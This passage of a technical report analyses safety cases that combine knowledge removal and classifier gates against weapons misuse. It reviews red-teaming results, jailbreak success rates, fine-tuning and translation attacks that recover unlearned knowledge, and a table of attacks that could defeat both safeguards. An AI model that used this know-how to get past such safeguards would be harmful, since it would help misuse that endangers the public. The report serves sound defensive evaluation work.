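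Adding a second leg can even lower confidence. In a third example, the expert began with 80% confidence that the failure rate was at most 1 in 1,000. Successful verification alone raised this to 96.6%, and 10,006 failure-free tests alone raised it to 99.96%, but both together raised it to only 96.7%. The expert thought that flawless software was very unlikely and that almost no other software could pass verification against a correct specification, while any software could pass against a faulty one. Passing verification therefore raised the probability of a faulty specification from about 0.04% to 3.7%.

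Testing can backfire by itself for a similar reason. In another example, 17,921 tests without a failure cut confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%, because a broken oracle had become a plausible explanation for the lack of failures. Littlewood and Wright searched for these cases, and they admit that some of the beliefs involved look unrealistic and take no position on whether real experts think this way. Still, adding a second argument leg can reduce confidence, whereas adding a second safeguard never reduces reliability if either safeguard can prevent the harm.

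### Choosing a rule for combining confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, offer simpler rules for everyday use. Assurance 2.0 is their method for building and reviewing safety cases. Reviewers look for objections and check the logic before anyone attaches a probability to the claims.

Bloomfield and Rushby used to multiply the confidence in every subclaim or, more cautiously, add up the doubts. They no longer recommend either calculation for general use. Both produce very low confidence in a large argument, and neither takes much account of why the argument has several subclaims. Their new rules depend on how the subclaims are related:

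- If diverse subclaims support the same claim by different means, the assessor multiplies the doubts. Confidence of 95% from testing and 90% from automated inspection of the code gives 99.5%.
- If the subclaims cover separate parts of the risk, the assessor takes an average weighted by the size of each part.
- If the subclaims may overlap heavily, the assessor uses only the higher confidence.
- If every subclaim is necessary and each builds on the one before, the assessor multiplies the confidences, taking each one on the condition that the earlier subclaims are true.

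For three subclaims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%, the combined confidence ranges from 55% to 99.7%, depending on the choice of old or new calculation.

Multiplying doubts also requires a sideclaim that the subclaims are diverse and independent. If the assessor is 90% confident of that, the 99.5% in the first rule falls to 89.5%, which is lower than the confidence from testing alone. Independence matters even more when the subclaims are weak. Two subclaims at 49% would give 74% if they were independent, but without that assumption the figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

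Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied the older rules to part of an inability argument about cyber misuse. That part claimed that the developer would take the AI system offline within seven days of a new type of attack, with one day to detect the attack, five to update the safety case and one to shut the system down. These steps and the conditions attached to them made seven uncertain components, and each needed about 99.3% confidence for the whole claim to reach 95%. With lower confidence levels, invented for illustration, multiplying them gave 20% confidence in the claim, and adding the doubts gave zero.

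When Bloomfield and Rushby reworked the example, they found that multiplication was the right method, because every step is necessary and depends on the one before. The old rules are therefore not to blame for these results. Barrett and colleagues suggest that several diverse arguments for one claim might work better. They also note that all three steps might rely on the same staff, budget and research, so the steps may not be independent.

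Such figures are probably more useful for comparing arguments than for deciding whether a model is safe. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners. Thirteen had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence, and one had a positive view.

### When removal and a gate make two legs

A removal test and a gate test do not automatically make a two-legged argument. It depends on what the developer claims. Suppose the developer is 90% confident that removal fails on at most 20% of harmful requests, and 90% confident that the gate fails on at most 5%. The table shows the confidence that these invented figures support:

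| Claimed attack success rate | What has to be true | Confidence if the doubts are independent | Confidence if both legs are always wrong together |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 20% | Either failure rate is right | 99% | 90% |
| At most 5% | The gate's failure rate is right | 90% | 90% |
| At most 1% | Both failure rates are right and the safeguards fail independently | At most 81% | At most 90% |

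Only the 20% claim has two lines of evidence that each support it on their own. The 1% claim in the combined argument depends on both test results, so doubt about either one weakens it. Partial removal lets the developer claim a lower attack success rate, but with less confidence.

When the two results share assumptions, they are more often both right, which seems to help the 1% claim, but they are also more often both wrong, as with the faulty grader.

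Better removal could provide a real second line of evidence. If the developer were 90% confident that removal, like the classifier gate, failed on at most 5% of requests, either result would be enough to support the 5% claim. Confidence in that claim would rise from 90% to 99% if the doubts about the two results were independent, but only to about 95% if half of each 10% doubt came from a shared source.

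### Assumptions that both legs can share

Only the removal leg depends on users not supplying the missing knowledge themselves, and only the gate leg depends on attackers not finding a jailbreak that the testers missed. Either assumption could be false while the other is true. The legs are more likely to share a definition of hazard, a question set, a grader, a red team and a threat model (a description of who might attack and how).

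Barrett and colleagues use a formula from Assurance 2.0 that shows what sharing costs. If a first test result has already raised confidence in a claim, a second result changes it by this ratio:

new confidence ÷ old confidence = P(second result, given the claim and the first result) ÷ P(second result, given the first result)

Suppose an assessor is 80% confident in a safety claim after one clean test, and the system would certainly pass a second test if the claim were true. If the second test reuses the same questions, the system might pass 75% of the time even if the claim were false, so a pass raises confidence only to 84%. If the second test uses new questions, and the system would pass only 25% of the time if the claim were false, a pass raises confidence to 94%.

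Knowledge removal and classifier gates both depend on someone's decision about what counts as dangerous. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier to find the harmful text to remove. Cunningham and colleagues describe a gate whose forerunner was trained on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about permitted and restricted content. If a developer used one such document to build both safeguards and write the test questions, no test would reveal a topic missing from the document. The developer could ask outside specialists to define the hazards for testing without seeing the document, but that would take scarce expert time and require the specialists to handle sensitive information.

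Test questions can overlap with a safeguard's training material even when nobody intends it. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filter's classifier partly on papers provided by WMDP, a benchmark of questions about weapons-related knowledge that they also used to test their models. Writing new multiple-choice questions takes fairly little work, while realistic tasks that follow an attacker's whole project take much more. Testers can count how often two safeguards fail together only by putting the same requests to both, so a developer may need a shared question set in addition to separate sets for checking each safeguard's failure rate.

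Using a different language model as the second grader is the cheapest change, but it may help less than it seems to. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as judge favours models that resemble it. Human experts could check a sample of answers, but this would cost more. For removal, multiple-choice questions need no grader, but they measure only what a model knows, not how well it can help.

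Checking the grader may be more useful than adding another grader. In a Bayesian network with made-up figures, Bloomfield and Rushby found that a faulty system had a 33% chance of passing its tests, partly because the oracle, which judges the test results, was poor. The chance fell to 13% when they required evidence that the specification was easy to test, which made a correct oracle more likely. A developer can make a similar check by running the questions and the grader on an unfiltered model with the gate switched off. If the test finds little dangerous help from that model, finding none with the safeguards in place is very weak evidence that they work.

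Skilled attackers are expensive, and using separate red teams for the classifier gate and the knowledge removal could double the cost. Anthropic's prototype of the gate that Cunningham and colleagues later improved withstood thousands of hours of human red teaming, which a second team might have to repeat. But the work can be divided by skill. Attacking a gate mostly means finding ways to word a request, while attacking removal also means fine-tuning the model and drawing out what it still knows. Separate specialists might therefore cost little more than one large team, as long as the developer does not need both groups to test everything.

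**The threat model** is the hardest assumption to separate, because both lines of evidence have to support a claim about the same attackers. If the developer plans for novices and an expert attacks, the results for knowledge removal and for the classifier gate may both be too optimistic. Outside reviewers can challenge the threat model, but both lines of evidence will still share one.

Outside review can also show how well the evidence supports the claim. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of a different inability argument, that a model could not secretly work against its developers. For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the test results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for narrow claims about behaviour in the tests, but only weak support for the broader claims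 that mattered for deployment. Adding a second line of evidence would not fix this weakness if it relied on the same inference from tests to real use.

Writing the assumptions down takes much less work than separating them, and it lets reviewers see which ones the two lines of evidence share. Developers do not always do this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework at 10% on stating the assumptions its assurance processes depend on.

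## What tests of each safeguard alone have found

The combined argument requires a failure rate for knowledge removal and another for the gate. Researchers have tested both safeguards thoroughly enough to show where each one fails, but almost none of their results is a failure rate that a developer could use directly in the calculation.

### What filtering leaves behind

O'Brien and colleagues ran the most detailed public test of data filtering. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). The models differed only in what the filter had removed from their training text, so the filter explains any difference in what they learned. The filter flagged documents that contained at least two of about 6,000 terms, then checked each flagged document more carefully. Together, these steps added less than 1% to the computation.

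The researchers tested for hazardous knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, which cover facts close to weapons work but are not dangerous themselves. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on these questions, so the researchers dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the options are never shown together, and the option to which the model assigns the highest probability counts as its answer. Random guessing scores about 25% on either version.

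| Training text | Multiple choice | Options shown separately | General ability (average of four tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list alone | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, plus the second check in the last stage of training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

When the options were shown separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, but on multiple choice they scored roughly halfway between guessing and the unfiltered model. The advantage over guessing could come from knowledge that slipped past the filter or from skill at multiple choice. O'Brien and colleagues suspected multiple-choice skill after tampering with the models' activations raised only the multiple-choice scores. A developer who reported just one of these tests could make removal look complete or half done.

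Filtering did little harm to the models' general ability, although it removed a lot of harmless text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that when O'Brien and colleagues' classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, 56% of what it flags is harmless. The unfiltered model was also weak. It had not been trained as a chat assistant and could answer few of the questions, so the experiment cannot show how much ability a model that could guide someone through a whole project would lose through filtering.

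### Who can put the knowledge back

An attacker who can train the model can try to teach it what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on two passes through 24,453 papers about hazardous biology. The training involved about 10,000 parameter updates and 305 million tokens, and took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model's. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of hazardous text, lost its effect after a small amount of the same training.

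In a shorter account of the work, O'Brien and colleagues call filtering resistant to tampering but not robust to it, because they expect that training on enough good text would defeat it. They also accept that anyone who can run 100 training steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. Getting the text may be harder, since the WMDP papers and questions cost more than $200,000 to put together. Filtering therefore protects best against amateurs, because a weapons programme might already have the text in its own laboratory records.

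Supplying the knowledge in a prompt is much easier than fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of hazardous biology papers, then asked their models each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given it. Any user of a monitored service who has the right paper can exploit this "open-book" weakness.

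How much it helps such a user is less clear. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the paper could read it without a model. Their questions were also meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the test shows that filtered models can look up an answer, but not whether they can explain a difficult method to a beginner or work out why an experiment failed. The filtered models' slightly lower open-book scores may mean background knowledge helps even with looking things up.

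### Larger models and missed documents

Commercial models are far larger than the models in these experiments, so a developer needs to know whether filtering works better or worse as models grow. Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to keep the neighbouring knowledge of biology. For each filtered model, they calculated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. By this measure, removing medical words and removing whole medical documents both worked better in larger models. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed only a seven-thousandth of the computation to match a model trained without the medical words, and about a thirtieth to match one trained without the documents.

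The largest filtered models also did only about as well as guessing would on two sets of medical exam questions. A language model acting as judge rated the token-filtered models' written answers to health questions correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

A ratio of 7,000 measures how much filtering delays learning, and doesn't mean that nearly all the knowledge was removed. The filtered models still got better at medicine as they grew, but more slowly. A filtered model might still acquire a dangerous skill after 7,000 times as much training as an unfiltered model needs, or 30 times as much if the developer filtered whole documents.

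Shilov and colleagues, by contrast, infer that larger models will need more accurate filters. They cite evidence that it takes roughly the same number of malicious documents to influence a large model as a small one. But that evidence is about text planted to corrupt a model. Rathi and Radford measured ordinary knowledge directly, so their result is more relevant here, although they only tested models of up to 1.8 billion parameters.

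Shilov and colleagues' own method, a form of knowledge localisation, is meant to work even when a filter makes mistakes. They reserve a small part of the model before training. Text labelled hazardous changes only that part, which they set to zero after training to delete what it learned. What the model learns from unlabelled hazardous text tends to end up there too, because the reserved part already responds most strongly to such text.

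The researchers tested the method on a small model trained on English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. The finished model predicted Spanish text about as well as an ordinary model trained on one million tokens of Spanish. With filtering, the model would have learned from all 144 million. In a second experiment, on Wikipedia, the method slowed training by about 6%. The idea is promising, but the largest model had only 254 million parameters, and the researchers measured how well it predicted text and did not test for dangerous abilities. They expect the method to share filtering's weakness to material supplied in a prompt.

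### Whether unlearning erases or hides

If unlearning erased knowledge, an unlearned model should need as much training to regain it as a model that never had it would need to learn it. Shilov and colleagues compared the two kinds of model, using Wikipedia as the training data and biology as the knowledge they tried to remove. They then fine-tuned each model on a mixture that was half biology until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model did.

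| How they removed biology | Steps to recover it | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and neighbouring subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Deleting a reserved part of the model | 350 | 92 million |

The unlearning method was RMU, which pushes a model's representation of unwanted text towards a random direction. Rathi and Radford also tested RMU and found that, just after unlearning, their model was much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models. Once fine-tuning began, it improved almost immediately, while the filtered models improved gradually. A very low score straight after unlearning is therefore poor evidence that the knowledge has gone.

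Circuit breaking also seems to hide knowledge rather than remove it, because the Wikipedia text that undid it contains too little hazardous biology for the model to have relearned the subject from it.

The evidence is less clear that filtering whole documents is much safer. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing token-level filtering took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues found that document filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier safeguards. The two studies used different models, comparison safeguards and measures, so it is hard to say why they disagree.

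The difference between hidden and erased knowledge matters less for attackers who can only send prompts. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking did about as well as filtering on ordinary questions and much better in the open-book test. But a developer should assume that unlearning will fail against a customer who can fine-tune the model, or a thief who has the weights, nearly as often as if no knowledge had been removed.

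### Red-teaming Anthropic's gates

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, invited 405 people to attack an early Anthropic gate. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. About 183 people actively took part, together spending more than 3,000 hours on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted as a success if its score for harmful detail was at least half that of answers from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports participants submitted succeeded on all ten questions, but nine succeeded on more than six.

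Some of the results had little to do with the classifiers. Many of the best reports scored well because their answers were so long, and the researchers believe those answers were less useful than their scores suggest. One report seemed to succeed on every question, but the researchers traced this to a software error that let users see a little more text after the gate had flagged it. The questions also varied a lot in difficulty. Four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest, so any overall failure rate depends heavily on which questions are chosen.

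This early gate was too strict for everyday use, as it refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic to Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical gate against chemical weapons. It raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. It blocked more than 95% of a set of prepared jailbreaks, compared with 14% for a model that had only refusal training. The 3,000 hours of attacks were on the early gate and the low refusal rate belongs to the later one, so it would be wrong for a safety case to present both figures as results for a single gate.

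Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the red team's prompts with different safeguards in place. With no safeguards, 16% of the prompts succeeded. Refusal training reduced this to 14%, a classifier on prompts to 2%, and classifiers on both prompts and answers to 0.5%. Most prompts failed even without safeguards, probably because the attackers had disguised their questions too heavily to get useful answers. If the 0.5% would all have succeeded on the unprotected model, the gate let through about 3% of the prompts that could have worked. That 3% is a better starting point than 0.5% for calculating joint failure.

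Cunningham and colleagues ran similar tests on four later designs, using eight questions for each. They counted a serious vulnerability whenever an attacker found a method that worked on more than five of the eight.

| Gate | Serious holes | Red-team attempts | Refusals on real traffic | Computation, compared with the oldest design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
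| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage gate | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final gate, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final gate. They found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, and no method that worked on all eight questions. The gate also clearly saves computation, which makes it practical to check every exchange.

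The gain in strength is less certain because so few holes were found. If holes turned up at random at each design's usual rate, only 198,000 attempts on the oldest design would have had about a 12% chance of finding one hole or none. For the exchange classifier, the chance would have been nearly 50%. The final gate may well be the strongest of the four, but a count of one hole is too small to prove it.

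The results also depend on how skilled the attackers are. The bounty programme found no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions, but expert red-teamers working outside it found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage gate, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The programme's results are therefore better evidence about attackers of ordinary skill than about the best ones.

Getting past a gate can also make the model less useful. When Cunningham and colleagues tested two kinds of jailbreak on a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. A developer can count this drop as some protection against misuse, though Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

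### Cheaper gates and uneven misses

The final Anthropic gate is cheap to run because a probe does most of the screening. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model doing the same job. The table compares the selected probe with a gate that uses the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash.

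| Kind of prompt | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| *Attacks missed* | | |
| Short, direct requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Requests that build up over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests that another model disguised | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| *Harmless prompts flagged* | | |
| Ordinary coding | 0.7% | 0.3% |
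| Legitimate security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |

The probe misses disguised requests almost 18 times as often as it misses known jailbreaks, so any single failure rate for this gate would depend mostly on the mix of attacks in the test. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

The miss rates depend partly on how the researchers set the probe's threshold. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare and false alarms annoy many people. A developer who gave false alarms less weight could catch more attacks with the same probe. The tests covered only prompts, so a gate that also reads answers might catch some attacks that the probe misses.

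Small design changes can make a probe miss many attacks. One simple probe that did well on other kinds of prompt missed 88% of attacks inside very long prompts. Sending uncertain cases, about 8% of prompts, to a language model produced fewer errors than using the probe or the language model alone, though the uncertainty in these results is wide.

Cunningham and colleagues' probe did better on weapons questions, missing about 1.4% of successful attacks in some 7,000 recorded exchanges. Cyber misuse may be harder to detect because it looks so much like ordinary programming. They also found that the scores of the probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier therefore blocked more attacks than combining two classifiers.

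A probe reads the activations of the model it guards, so filtering that model's training text could make the probe less accurate. Rathi and Radford found that a probe on their filtered models could still tell medical text from other text, and at larger sizes it did so almost as well as a probe on an unfiltered model. However, it did poorly at telling one branch of medicine from another. Filtering might therefore make it harder for a developer to block one dangerous topic while allowing closely related ones.

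### Hazards that look like ordinary biology

Red teams usually start with an obviously harmful question and try to disguise it, but a request can also look innocent because the danger is in an attached file. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 46 invented tasks of this second kind and 61 routine tasks from published biology, many of which contained alarming words. They tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Refusal rates ranged from 1% to 62% on the hazardous tasks and from 7% to 74% on the routine ones. Nearly every combination refused a larger share of the routine tasks than of the hazardous ones.

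Most refusals came from the companies' gates, before the model started the task. OpenAI's gate, for instance, blocked GPT-5.5 from 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself refused another 4%. Combinations that refused more of the hazardous tasks also refused more of the routine ones, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the gates were reacting to wording rather than the biology. Models that got as far as examining the data sometimes detected hazards that the gates had missed, but too few did so to support a firm conclusion.

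The test counts any attempt by the model at a hazardous task as a failure to refuse, whether or not the answer would be useful, so a refusal rate of 1% does not mean an attack success rate of 99%. Someone who could prepare such a file would probably also know more biology than the novices in many threat models. For a developer worried about trained biologists, though, these results are more relevant than those of the bounty programmes.

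When a commercial service refuses a request, outsiders cannot tell which part of the gate was responsible. LatchBio, a company that helped write the benchmark, therefore tested six openly available classifiers alone, on 33 of the hazardous tasks and 40 of the routine ones. According to LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, the best classifier, Llama Guard 4, caught 76% of the hazardous tasks but refused 55% of the routine ones. Nemotron accepted 88% of the routine tasks but caught only 9% of the hazardous ones. Shieldstral rated the hazardous tasks as safer on average than the routine ones, so no threshold could make it useful.

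Even when the classifiers were right to refuse a request, they often did so for the wrong reason. Llama Guard 4's category for weapons, including biological ones, flagged legitimate research 34 times and real hazards only three times. The model flagged most of the hazards as misuse of computer code. Most of these classifiers are general-purpose products with no mention of biological weapons, so the results are weak evidence about how a gate trained specifically for this job would perform. They are a good reason not to assume that a general classifier covers biology.

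Gates also differ greatly in how often they block legitimate requests. *RefusalBench* (2026) compared 19 models on matched biology prompts that differed only in their subject and its level of risk. Nine models refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts, but their refusal rates on harmless prompts ranged from 3% to 91%. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that cautious models mostly refused harmless questions close to dangerous topics. This suggests that the models misjudge the boundary between harmless and dangerous questions more than they react to biology in general, and defining that boundary more clearly might help.

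Such results go out of date quickly. SecureBio saw large changes in the models' behaviour within three months. LatchBio later found that Grok 4.6 did better on BioSecBench-Refusal than any other model it had tested, and much better than earlier versions of Grok. A company can make its gate better or worse overnight, whereas a test of what a model knows stays valid until the weights change.

### Why the two sets of scores do not multiply

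Researchers evaluate knowledge removal mainly by measuring what a model still knows, and classifier gates by which attacks they stop. These tests don't measure the share of harmful requests on which each safeguard fails, which is needed for a safety argument that combines the two.

| Test | One trial | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | A factual question | The model picks the right answer | 34–35% on multiple choice |
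| Shilov and colleagues | A fine-tuning run | The model recovers the knowledge | After 350 steps |
| Sharma and colleagues | A prepared jailbreak | The answer covers at least a quarter of the harmful topics | Under 5% |
| Cunningham and colleagues | A red-team attempt | A method works on more than five of eight questions | 1 in 198,000 |
| Kramár and colleagues | A prompt | The probe misses an attack | 2.4–42.5% |
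| Wintermute and colleagues | A task with a hidden hazard | The system does not refuse | 38–99% |

Even a quiz score is hard to turn into a failure rate. A common correction for guessing assumes that a model has either learned an answer or picks at random. On that assumption, O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model had learned 24% of the multiple-choice answers, and the model with the second check had learned 12%. When the options were shown separately, the figures were 15% and 2%. So removal failed on either 12% or 2% of questions, depending on the test, and left either half or about a sixth of what the unfiltered model had learned. None of these figures is the share of attackers' requests that the model could usefully answer, because a quiz tests only facts.

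Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 1 in 198,000 measures how hard it was to find a way past the gate, so it is even further from a failure rate for harmful requests. Once an attacker has found a way past, the gate fails on most of the questions they ask. A developer who multiplied removal's 12% by 1 in 198,000 would get a meaningless risk estimate of less than one in a million.

Grading can also hide the benefit of knowledge removal. Sharma and colleagues compared each answer with what a model produced without safeguards. If a developer removed a model's knowledge and then used that same model as the baseline, the baseline answers would contain little hazardous detail. An attacker could succeed by getting half of that small amount, and the test would show no benefit from removal. The baseline therefore has to be a model that still has its hazardous knowledge.

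The removal and gate studies also covered different subjects and models. The removal studies used biology quizzes, medicine, Spanish and Wikipedia articles, with models of at most 6.9 billion parameters. The gates guarded large commercial models against questions about weapons and cyberattacks. None of these studies put the same realistic requests to a cleaned model without a gate and to a gated model that kept its knowledge, then graded all the answers by one fixed standard. A developer would have to do this to get two rates that belong in one calculation.

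## Which attacks could defeat both safeguards

A developer who can't validly combine the two safeguards' failure rates in one calculation can still ask which attacks would get past both. Dung and Mai (2025) offer a method for this in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They list failure modes, which are conditions that give a safety technique a non-negligible chance of failing, and mark in a table which techniques each condition affects.

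Dung and Mai compare alignment techniques, which aim to stop an AI system from causing harm of its own accord, so their results do not carry over to misuse. They also call their analysis exploratory because it rests on argument, not experiments. Their layout still suits the two misuse safeguards. In the table below, "measured" means someone has tested the safeguard against that kind of attack, usually with harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, and "inferred" means the entry follows from how the safeguard works.

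| Attack | Data filtering | Unlearning | Classifier gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording or translating a request | Mostly holds (measured with other changes to the prompt) | Often gives way, depending on the method (measured) | Copes with rewording, weaker on translation (measured) |
| Encoding a request | Holds (inferred) | May give way, as with rewording (inferred) | Stops most attacks but not the best ones (measured) |
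| Splitting a task into innocent parts | Holds only where a part needs hazardous knowledge (inferred) | The same, if innocent wording does not reveal the knowledge (inferred) | Often fails (measured) |
| Supplying the missing knowledge | Fails on look-up questions (measured) | Circuit breaking holds on look-up questions (measured) | May recognise the supplied text (inferred) |
| Fine-tuning the model | Weakens slowly (measured) | Fails quickly (measured) | Stays in place but may suit the changed model less well (inferred) |
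| Stealing or downloading the weights | Holds until the attacker has fine-tuned enough (measured) | Fails after a little fine-tuning (measured) | Gone (inferred) |

### Rewording and hidden knowledge

Unlearning can leave a model with something like a classifier gate inside it. Barez and colleagues cite a finding that much of the effect of RMU and similar methods comes from noise that disrupts the model once it detects a harmful context, while the knowledge itself may remain. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) explored the related idea that unlearned models react to technical vocabulary, and tried replacing the jargon in questions with common words. If unlearning works this way, a request that does not look harmful may get past both safeguards for the same reason.

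In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) measured how much unlearned knowledge a change of language can reveal. They taught models facts in one language, many about invented people, and made the models unlearn those facts in the same language. They then asked for the facts in 173 other combinations of language and script. With RMU, the models lost all the measurable knowledge in the original language, but they lost at least 90% of it in only 18% of the others. In the worst language, three-quarters remained. GradDiff, another unlearning method, removed at least 90% in 71% of the other languages, but on average it left models scoring below one that had never seen the facts.

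Writing a question in a different alphabet could defeat both safeguards. After one model unlearned facts through Hindi questions written in Latin letters, the probability it gave to one correct answer fell from 54% to almost zero. For the same question in ordinary Hindi script, the probability fell only from 98% to 96%. These facts were harmless and newly taught, so the result may differ for knowledge that a model has absorbed from thousands of documents.

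The evidence on hazardous biology is mixed. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) found that adding irrelevant Hindi text to the prompt raised one unlearned model's score on WMDP's biology questions to 57.3%, but other unlearning methods withstood such changes better. Such scores can also mislead. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) describes an attack that seemed to bring a model's score back up to 53.9% when the researchers checked only which answer letter the model rated most likely. When the model had to write out its answer, the score was 26.3%, about what guessing would give.

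*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) goes further and classes RMU as erasure because prompts alone did not bring the knowledge back, though it accepts that light fine-tuning can. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), paraphrasing made no difference to a different method on a small model. Rewording can therefore defeat both safeguards with some unlearning methods, but not all. A developer can check a particular method by trying the prompts that got past the gate on the unlearned model with the gate switched off.

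Translation is probably the form of rewording most likely to defeat both safeguards. *ICCU* (2026) reports that a classifier trained to detect forbidden topics handled paraphrases well but did much worse on translated questions. The classifier was not a commercial gate for weapons topics. The weakness also looks fixable, because a system built on a multilingual representation of text stayed reliable in the same test.

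Rewording a prompt can extract much less hazardous knowledge from a model trained on filtered data. O'Brien and colleagues put 16 solved questions before each test question and, in a separate attack, added text that a program had optimised to draw out correct answers. Neither attack raised the filtered models' scores to the unfiltered model's level. Filtering held up better than circuit breaking against the optimised text but worse against the solved questions.

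Rewording a request could still help against a filtered model in two ways. A filter built from English terms may miss hazardous text in other languages, so the model may have learned hazardous information from Russian text, for example. If the gate is also weaker in Russian, translating a request into Russian would defeat both safeguards. A capable model might also work out a missing fact from the ordinary science it learned. The models in public filtering experiments are too small to show how often this would happen.

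### What a disguise costs the attacker

A request in code is harder for a gate to recognise, but it can also be harder for the model to answer well. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss its name and a definition:

jailbreak tax = (accuracy without a jailbreak − accuracy with it) ÷ accuracy without it

Accuracy under a jailbreak is calculated only on the questions the model did not refuse, so the jailbreak tax measures the quality of the help rather than how often the attack works. Grading a model's instructions for a real weapon would be difficult, so the researchers mostly trained models to refuse harmless questions about maths and biology, and then jailbroke them. One attack reduced the model's accuracy in maths by 92%, while others barely reduced accuracy.

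Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced the capabilities of larger models at least as much as those of smaller ones. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tried 28 jailbreaks on Claude models and found that stronger models lost less. The average loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 but 7.7% for the much stronger Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting. The results may differ because the studies used different kinds of attack. Most of the 28 were ciphers, which stronger models decode better. Some attacks in the earlier study had another model rewrite the question, and no target model can recover information lost in the rewriting. The newer study is the better guide to commercial models because most of its attacks came from people who had attacked real safeguards.

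Zhu and colleagues also ran the attacks against Anthropic's working gate, using 25 harmful biology prompts. Most attacks almost never got through. The table shows the main exceptions.

| Attack | Share of prompts that got past the gate | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Complex ciphers | 52–92% | About a third |
| One attack without a cipher | Up to 84% | 10–14% |
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 92–100% | Under 5% |

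Boundary Point Jailbreaking is an automated search for text that gets a question past the classifier gate but leaves it readable. It takes more skill and resources than most attacks, so the drop in answer quality that jailbreaks often cause probably protects better against amateurs than against experts.

After some of its knowledge is removed, a model can lose less accuracy before it stops being useful to an attacker. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker needs a model that answers at least half of a project's questions correctly. The original model answers 90%, or 60% if the attacker uses a cipher that reduces its accuracy by a third. Partial removal also lowers accuracy to 60% if the attacker can ask in plain words, so neither safeguard is enough alone. But an attacker who needs the cipher to pass the gate, and then queries the model with knowledge removed, gets only 40%. With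 Boundary Point Jailbreaking instead of the cipher, accuracy would be about 57%, and the attack would succeed.

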